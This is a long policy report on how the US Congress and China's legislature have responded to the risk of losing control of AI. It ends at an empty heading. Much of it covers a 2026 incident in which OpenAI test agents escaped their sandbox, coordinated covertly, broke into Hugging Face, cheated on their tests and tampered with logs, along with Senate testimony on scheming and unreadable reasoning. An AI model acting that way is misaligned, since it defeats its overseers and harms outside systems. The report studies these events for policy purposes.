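# How the US Congress and China's National People's Congress have dealt with uncontrollable AI

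## The risk, the two legislatures and what being ahead would mean

The United States Congress and China's National People's Congress (NPC) are the national legislatures of the two leading countries in artificial intelligence. Both face the question of how to respond to the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI systems. Each works alongside an executive that can usually act faster. The US executive consists of the president and the federal agencies, while China's is the State Council, the country's cabinet. The leadership of the Communist Party stands above both the State Council and the NPC. Whether either legislature is ahead of its executive or behind it depends a good deal on what counts as action.

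### What loss of control means

Loss of control (失控 in Chinese) is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This definition is close to the one in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes in full. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, defines it more narrowly, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

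Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions. They found no agreement on whether lost control can be regained, or on how capable a system must be before the term applies. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses an even broader definition, which includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example.

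In misuse, a person wants to cause harm and the AI system helps, as when a criminal gets instructions for a weapon. Loss of control can happen without anyone wanting harm. The distinction matters because many bills and rules address only misuse, and a duty to refuse requests for weapon instructions does nothing to stop a system from escaping its test environment when no malicious user is involved. Lawmakers also often use the phrase "catastrophic risk", meaning mass death or comparable damage, which can cover misuse, loss of control or both, depending on each text's definitions. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight. Loss of control can also be slow and passive, if people hand over so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them.

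Experts disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome; others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must all hold: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because AI agents (programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own) still failed at long tasks, though that reason looked weaker by July.

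### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models, running as agents with reduced safeguards, were in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and from about 10 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They were looking for answers to the test; a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind it. OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called the incident a "warning shot" and described dangerous actions "that no human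 directed". The same day, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

The incident was plainly loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal wording, since the agents went well beyond the scope of their task, but it does not meet the stricter international definition, because Hugging Face's staff stopped the activity on their systems and OpenAI took the main model out of use. On the Apollo scale it probably belongs near the bottom, under "deviation". It was certainly not ordinary misuse, because there was no human attacker. Much of what Congress did later was a response to this incident. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, an AFP dispatch from mid-September 2026, includes it among the events behind the warnings lawmakers faced when they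 returned from recess.

### How a bill moves through Congress

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill, though members sometimes do so at the president's request. The chamber then normally refers the bill to a committee, and many bills go no further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones get attention. If the chair wants a bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

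In the House, leaders of the majority party generally decide what reaches the floor. The House considers most of the bills it takes up under a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. The Senate is slower by design. No rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so a minority can hold it up until a larger majority, usually three-fifths of the Senate, votes to end debate.

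Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and a veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. Overrides are rare, so Congress generally has to accommodate the president's position beforehand. This all has to happen within one two-year Congress. The one that began in January 2025 ends in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any AI bill that is unfinished by then.

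A hearing needs none of these votes. A committee invites witnesses, who submit written statements, speak briefly and take questions from members. Hearings put claims about a risk on the public record and draw the attention of other members and the press. They can also be part of oversight, in which Congress examines how laws operate and how agencies carry them out. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes oversight as an indispensable source of information for Congress.

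Congressional committees can subpoena testimony or documents from officials and private persons, and *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) explains how Congress can use its contempt power against those who refuse. The majority party controls most of this power. A senator or representative who does not chair a committee can write to a company and ask for answers, but cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena alone. Congress would need to pass a law to make developers test their models or keep a means of shutting them down, because a hearing cannot impose those duties.

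### How a law moves through the NPC

The full NPC has nearly 3,000 delegates and meets once a year, usually in March, for a week or a little more. Between meetings, the NPC Standing Committee, with about 175 members, does most of the lawmaking. *Year in Review* (Changhao, 2025) counted six Standing Committee sessions in 2025, totaling 24 days. That year the NPC and its Standing Committee enacted six new laws and made major changes to thirteen.

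A Chinese law usually starts as an entry in a plan. The Standing Committee has had five-year legislative plans since 1993. It has also had annual plans since 2008, according to the archive of NPC Observer, a site that follows the legislature. The Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff, drafts both kinds. The State Council has its own annual plan, and the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires the projects in it to fit with those of the legislature. An entry in any of these plans is an intention to legislate and does not include a draft text.

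Drafting comes next and can take years. NPC Observer's *FAQs* (2025) lists three usual drafters: a State Council agency, one of the NPC's special committees, or the Legislative Affairs Commission. The NPC's own bodies may organise the drafting if a law is comprehensive or fundamental, which could matter for a single statute on AI.

The Standing Committee then reviews the bill, by default at three separate sessions. Two are enough if there is broad agreement, and one is enough if the bill is also very narrow, partly amends an existing law or responds to an emergency. After a review, the Standing Committee normally publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment. A bill passes by a simple majority of all the committee's members, and the president, who cannot veto it, signs an order to promulgate the law. For 51 bills that went through three reviews in the last full NPC term, NPC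 Observer puts the average time from first review to passage at about ten months. The committee can move faster, as it did in April 2025 when it passed a law on private business after three reviews in quick succession, without the customary public comment on the second draft.

NPC delegates can also propose laws, though news reports sometimes overstate the importance of these proposals. Thirty delegates can submit a bill together, typically without draft text. The session's presidium almost always refers such bills to a special committee, which reports back by the end of the year. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) reports that the committee handling one AI bill promised to study the matter so that an AI law might enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

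The Communist Party makes decisions at several of these stages. Article 3 of the Legislation Law places all legislation under the Party's leadership. Party directives can add projects to the plans, and the staff who revise a draft between reviews take the leadership's views into account. Under Xi Jinping, the Party has repeatedly told the Standing Committee to seek the leadership's instructions on major issues, and NPC Observer thinks the committee is unlikely to depart from them. The full NPC has never voted down an item on its agenda. The Standing Committee has once failed to get a majority for a bill and has four times shelved one indefinitely, most recently in 2017. Drafts can also change considerably before they pass, so the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But when a bill on a politically important subject stalls or speeds up, the decision may well have been the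 Party's rather than the legislators'.

### Which Chinese rules outrank which

Three kinds of national instrument matter for AI, all of them below the constitution.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who signs it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The NPC or its Standing Committee | The president | Must not contravene the constitution |
| State Council regulation | The State Council | The premier | Must not contravene the constitution or laws; the Standing Committee can annul it |
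| Departmental rule | A ministry or regulator | The head of that body | Must have a basis in higher rules; the State Council can change or annul it |

Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, the ministries and regulators in the last row may not add to the obligations of citizens or organisations unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives them grounds to. Only the NPC and its Standing Committee can define crimes and set their punishments, so a regulator could not make it a crime to release an AI system that nobody can shut down.

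Departmental rules rank low, but companies have to obey them. A ministry can adopt one at its own meeting, without three reviews in the Standing Committee. Most of China's binding AI rules are departmental rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

In some fields, the Legislation Law provides for the executive to act first. The legislature can authorise the State Council to regulate part of a matter otherwise reserved for law, then legislate once the regulation has been tested in practice. The NPC has therefore not necessarily fallen behind when the executive acts before it does.

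### Four measures of being ahead

A legislature can be ahead of its executive in one respect and behind in another, so it makes sense to date each step separately. This report compares Congress with the White House and its agencies. It compares the NPC with the State Council and its ministries, and separately with the Party leadership. Texts that deal only with misuse do not count on any measure.

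Naming the risk officially is the easiest step. A public body does this when it records the danger of losing control of AI in its own documents or proceedings. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, lists loss of control as a systemic risk. The Code also contains commitments for developers, but the listing alone would be enough for this step.

Publishing a proposed duty takes more work, because someone has to write down who must do what and let the public read it. A plan entry or a promised bill does not meet that requirement. NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) covers an example from outside AI, a draft that China's Ministry of Justice released on 5 June 2025. Anyone could comment on the proposed procedures until 5 July, when they were not yet binding.

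A binding duty is in force once developers must comply with it, which may be months after the vote. Voluntary commitments and accords do not count as binding duties, even if every large company signs them. California's Senate Bill 53 is a state-level example of a binding duty. According to Stix and colleagues, it requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.

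The remaining measure is obtaining information from developers, whether by reporting duty, subpoena or request. Facts about a system or an incident must reach someone outside the company, and the terms on which they are shared matter as much as the quantity. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, while the company's own timeline runs from 12 May to 19 July.

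## What Congress has heard about loss of control

### Testimony in 2023

On 16 May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the minority. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the industry. Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, and suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. The senators mostly had other concerns. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs.

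The same subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023 with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei's most urgent warning was that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Bengio and Russell spoke more directly about systems that escape human control. Russell asked for a compulsory kill switch, which developers would have to use to shut a system down if it broke into other computers or copied itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into other computers almost exactly three years later, federal law still did not require a kill switch. Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for an AI law in September 2023, with licences and an independent oversight body, but Congress never enacted it.

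Meanwhile Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023. The one on 6 December dealt with risk, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and "doomsday scenarios". Bengio and Russell attended, along with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and at least one well-known sceptic, the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Participants' written statements became public, but the discussion did not. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that neither press nor public could observe any of the nine meetings, and that the resulting report emphasised new funding and had little on guardrails.

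Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the format in 2023, also think the secrecy helped to defeat the AI bills of that period. That is hard to show, because the two public Judiciary hearings didn't lead to a law either. The secrecy more clearly left a gap in the public record, which includes Russell's answer to a senator in July 2023 but no official transcript of what senators asked him that December.

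### Competition with China and cyber defence, 2025 to mid-2026

Altman's next major appearance, after Republicans gained control of both chambers in January 2025, went very differently. On 8 May 2025 he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, asked him whether the United States was still ahead of China. Altman said yes, though not by much. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, Cruz also asked all four witnesses what European-style regulation would do, and by his account they all agreed it would be disastrous.

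Fox Business's account of the hearing does not mention loss of control, but Cruz had already discussed the risk on his podcast, where he asked Elon Musk, the owner of the AI company xAI, about killer robots wiping out humanity. Musk put the chance at 20% within a decade. Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. That preference makes sense for weapons that their owners can control, but the developer's nationality would matter little if nobody could control the system.

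The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025 with Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Thomas Mahnken, a defence scholar. Competition was again the main subject, but Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that no AI system should be released until people knew it was safe, whichever country had built it. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that every government would have to deal with. The committee had no power to act on bills, so other committees would have had to take the concern further.

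The House Homeland Security Committee took up advanced AI next, mostly as a problem of cyber attack and defence. At one of its hearings, in December 2025, members of both parties were still working out how to regulate AI threats, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican who chairs the oversight subcommittee, called the hearing an "exploratory exercise" for members who were not experts.

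On 4 June 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity panel held a hearing on frontier models and AI agents. The witnesses included the head of Google's threat intelligence group and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers (House Homeland Security Committee, *The AI Security Landscape*). *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript. The hearing mainly concerned attackers who use AI and defenders who use it against them, although its title already mentioned agents about five weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

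### Letters and private briefings in September 2026

Congress was in recess for much of the time that the Hugging Face incident was becoming public. Its activity in September was a response partly to the incident and partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic on 8 September with a public warning that the company and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. The next day, two senators wrote to Altman.

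Hawley's letter opened an inquiry by the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which he chairs. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, he put 16 questions to OpenAI and asked for records of its policies and its handling of rogue AI activity by 1 October. He accused the company of redacting important details and of recklessly continuing its tests after noticing the agents misbehaving. He also objected that OpenAI had decided what its outside reviewers could look at. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes a passage in which he cites three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Those are personal estimates, and the incident is little evidence for or against them, but it was new for a Republican chair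 to give human extinction as a reason for an investigation.

In his letter, Blumenthal instead asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to communicate and coordinate. Reuters had found such messages on a German-language wiki and more than ten other sites. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) presents the two letters as evidence of growing concern in both parties. Only Hawley's letter was backed by an official inquiry, since Blumenthal was now in the minority. There seems to have been no public report that OpenAI answered either letter by 1 October.

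Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Sanders conceded in his invitation, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, that Congress was "far behind where we should be". Schumer, by then minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. According to The Straits Times, he wanted it to cover the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. Only the first clearly bears on loss of control.

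A closed briefing may well teach senators better than a public hearing, since nobody is performing for the cameras and experts can discuss weaknesses that attackers might exploit. But the public sees only the invitation and a list of speakers, much as in 2023.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley's subcommittee held its public hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", three weeks after his letter. Five witnesses testified under oath:

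| Witness | Position | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | President of METR, which tests frontier models | People often cannot supervise agents in detail; developers should disclose more |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive of Apollo Research | Models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director of the AI Futures Project, formerly at OpenAI | Companies may soon hand AI research over to AI |
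| Paul Ohm | Law professor at Georgetown University | Congress should make liability for AI agents clearer and stricter |
| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president of the industrial security firm Dragos | AI makes existing attacks faster and easier |

Altman was not among them. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but the company that knew the most about the incident was speaking to Congress only in private and not under oath.

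#### What METR told the senators

Painter, who supplied most of the facts, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the break-in. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports him saying that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. The break-in was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, which draws on METR's August report, links the break-in to the cheating: the agents worried that the automated scoring system would notice the cheating, so they set out to learn how it worked.

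The log tampering makes the incident more worrying than a search for test answers would have been, because people need logs to notice that something has gone wrong and to know when to intervene. A system that only cheats leaves that evidence in place. In this case, people still found out and stopped the agents.

More broadly, Painter said that people often cannot follow AI agents' work in detail, because agents can now finish tasks that would take a human expert days, and they work so fast and in such numbers. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter called for government and companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and incidents in which agents behave in unwanted ways. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's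 testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he emphasised giving policymakers reliable facts about observed behaviour.

Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers don't know how many such incidents there are, because companies may never report many of them.

#### Warnings about the next systems

Hobbhahn described "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing another goal, and said that researchers already see it. He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development, including while the company uses it only internally. He also wanted developers to preserve the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they act, which people can read to check on them. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before systems communicated in a form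 that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," said Hobbhahn. He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was partly not English and that they could not fully understand. Other models could be trained to translate it, he said, but that approach looked brittle to him and he knew of no reliable solution.

Kokotajlo went furthest. In Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he puts the chance that AI companies automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People would then resemble a board of directors over a company staffed by AIs, and would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on. He gave three reasons to expect that misbehaviour will become harder to spot:

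- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will be weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.
- The chain of thought is becoming less informative.
- Models are getting good enough at hacking to cover their tracks.

He added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had gone through some alignment training and apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

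The 50% figure is one forecaster's guess. Hobbhahn, who also thought AI research could be automated within two years, leads an organisation that exists to study these dangers. No witness from a frontier developer was there to dispute what either of them said. Their claims about present systems are better supported than their forecasts, because the agents in the incident exceeded their task and hid it.

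Kokotajlo also told the senators that outsiders had been able to check very little. He said there had been several rogue groups of agents, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, but that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on the premises. He asked Congress for much more transparency. He also asked the government to make companies use far less of their computing power for AI research and development, perhaps a tenth instead of the half that recent estimates suggest. Transparency had support on the subcommittee, but none of the press accounts mentions a senator endorsing the computing limit.

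#### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Hawley spent much of the hearing on liability. He argued that AI agents are products, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the company should pay. The day before, he had announced a liability bill that would cover reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users.

Ohm agreed that some existing law could apply, such as state negligence and product-liability law and the ban on unfair or deceptive practices that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Criminal law fits less well, because hacking statutes generally require proof of intent and their drafters had human offenders in mind. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless, at least for deaths, physical injuries and damage to critical infrastructure.

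Ohm's standard differs from Hawley's in what a victim would have to prove. To show that a company was reckless, a victim generally has to prove that it knew about the danger and chose to disregard it. The evidence for that is in internal logs and messages, which Hawley was struggling to get from OpenAI even as a senator. Strict liability would remove much of that difficulty.

Under either standard, a company pays only after the damage is done. A company that expects to pay for a hospital outage has a reason to test more carefully, so liability could help prevent smaller failures. It does much less to prevent an irreversible loss of control, because in the extreme case no one would be left to sue, and even in less extreme cases a company cannot pay more than it owns.

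#### Voluntary pledges and China

The day before the hearing, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety, which Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal, who took part in the hearing, objected that a company that is only morally bound can decide to stop being so. Kim also wanted something firmer than what might turn out to be "empty declarations".

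The objection is right about enforcement. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise may damage its reputation, but no regulator can fine it and no court can order it to comply. Blumenthal preferred the testing bill he sponsors with Hawley.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stayed closer to the president's position. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the danger of falling behind China, and Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about ways to legislate on incident reporting. The split did not follow party lines exactly, since Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also feared that a slowdown would put the country at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits. Gallego doubted that China would go without limits, and asked why a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely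 would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. Both sides seem to have relied on assumptions about Beijing. China's requirements for its developers are on record, and it would have been useful to hear from a witness about them.

Finally, Gaudette described a case of ordinary misuse, an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed a human attacker towards the plant's controls and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Many small American utilities, he said, lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly, which would leave them as exposed to a runaway agent as to a criminal.

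### What the hearings have achieved

The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Bipartisan talks on a Senate bill had already stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the November election.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) offers the witnesses' written testimony for download, so anyone drafting a bill can use its numbers and recommendations. Congress has had material on the risk of losing control of AI in its proceedings since 2023, but in 2026 witnesses could describe an event that had already happened.

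It is harder to judge how much pressure Congress has put on OpenAI. The company told Roll Call that it wanted to work with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but this commits it to little while no such law is close to passing. It published its long account of the incident in August, before either senator wrote to Altman, so their letters did not prompt it.

By early December, there was little public sign that the inquiry had obtained documents. Other investigators had gone further. On 1 October, the day of Hawley's deadline, California's attorney general Rob Bonta announced that he had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* adds that attorneys general from 15 states were also seeking information, and that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.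 In November, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If the state wins, the court can order remedies, which a Senate subcommittee has no power to do.

Congress does have subpoenas, so the gap is partly a matter of will, but it is also partly a matter of expertise. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, whose argument Common Dreams reports, point out that no federal agency has both the mandate and the technical skill to investigate an incident like this one, and that as far as they know everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They would like a body that only Congress can create, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board,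 which can compel evidence after a plane crash and whose rules require airlines to preserve the wreckage. A committee that meets for an afternoon is a poor substitute, because someone has to secure the logs before the company deletes or edits them and then spend weeks reading them.

Congress seems to have held no public hearing on loss of control between October and early December. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the head of the White House's new task force on superintelligence to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. In the first week of December, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared at one private and one public hearing on China's access to chips. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing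 AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Democrats preparing to set limits on AI once they take control of Congress in January.

One of the first hearings under the new majority will be on AI risks. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, announced it in November along with a report she had requested from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) describes the GAO's covert tests, in which investigators got four popular AI systems to write workable plans for terrorist attacks, each in under 12 hours. This evidence is all about misuse by people. Congress's investigators could gather it without asking a developer's permission because anyone can use those products. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a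 company's internal test, which outsiders could not have reached in the same way.

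## The Hawley-Blumenthal bill to test AI before release

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, a year before Hawley's subcommittee met to discuss rogue agents. The bill would set up a Department of Energy programme through which federal officials could test the most powerful models themselves. The largest developers would have to take part, and it would be illegal for them to release a model if they did not. The bill also defines loss of control, which suggests that it is meant to address more than misuse.

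### The frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed stricter rules in September 2023. Under their outline, companies would have needed a government licence to develop powerful or high-risk models. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) quotes their two examples, GPT-4 and facial recognition. A new oversight body would have had the power to audit companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, private citizens could also have sued AI companies, which could not have claimed protection under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

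CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the outline's five headings: licensing, accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. None of them is about losing control of AI, although a licensing body could presumably have considered it. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported at the time that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, but the testing bill came two years later. It drops the licence and the independent body, but it has a numerical threshold where the outline had only the example of GPT-4.

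In April 2024 four other senators published a framework on extreme AI risks: the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. According to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), it was the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with such risks. The senators wanted federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. But they aimed to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and Government Technology's *Congressional Framework Would Address Extreme AI Risks* reports that their letter described catastrophic risks in much the same terms. The usual fear with such threats is that a person will use AI to make a weapon or attack a network.

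The framework that Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed in 2024 dealt only with misuse, at least in its stated aims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees a significant chance that advanced AI will threaten humanity's existence. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators but asked them to widen the scope, because autonomous systems that people struggle to control could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. Officials inspecting frontier models under the framework might still have come across a model that resisted control, but the framework did not call for them to look for one.

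### What developers would have to do

The 2025 bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need about 116 days of continuous work to reach that number. The threshold depends only on the size of the training run, regardless of what the finished model can do.

Developers of these systems would have to take part in the Energy Department's programme. They would also have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials that the programme needs. These may include:

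- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training and which let anyone with suitable hardware and software run a copy;
- the interface engine or other implementation of the system;
- detailed information about the training and the model's architecture.

A developer that fails to do either may not "deploy" the system, which means giving anyone access to it outside the developer's custody, including through a sale or an open-source release. A developer that violates either the duties or the bar on deployment is fined at least $1 million a day.

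The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. Its testers would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and would try to "jailbreak" each model, or get round its safeguards. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent third-party assessments. Much of the testing would be classified.

### One model from training to release

Suppose the bill has become law, the programme is running, and a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold.

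1. The company comes under the law. The definition of a covered developer includes a person who takes steps to start a training run, so the duty to take part may begin before the model is finished. That is not certain, because a system counts as "advanced" only if the company has trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. When training ends, the Secretary asks for the weights, the code and a description of the training data. The company hands them over. It would have had to hand over nothing if the Secretary had not asked.
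3. The department's testers attack the model and record how it behaves, including whether it deceives them or tries to avoid being shut down.
4. The department gives the company a formal report that identifies the risks and safety measures it has evaluated.
5. The company releases the model.

The bill sets no pass mark and does not let the Secretary block a release because a model did badly in the tests. A company that cooperated fully could lawfully sell a model even if the government had just watched it deceive its operators. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban that lasts until a model meets the required safety criteria, but the only criteria in the bill are participation and disclosure.

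Now suppose the company refuses to hand over the weights and releases the model anyway. The penalty is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, so after 30 days of unlawful deployment the company owes at least $30 million. It has broken both the duty to disclose and the bar on deployment, and the bill leaves open whether a court should count the two separately, which would double the minimum to $60 million.

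Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the fine as high enough to stop companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. That seems optimistic, because a full year at the minimum rate comes to $365 million, and a company that expected to earn billions from a model might decide to pay. The fine would be a much better deterrent if courts set it well above the minimum for a deliberate refusal.

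### What the testers would look for

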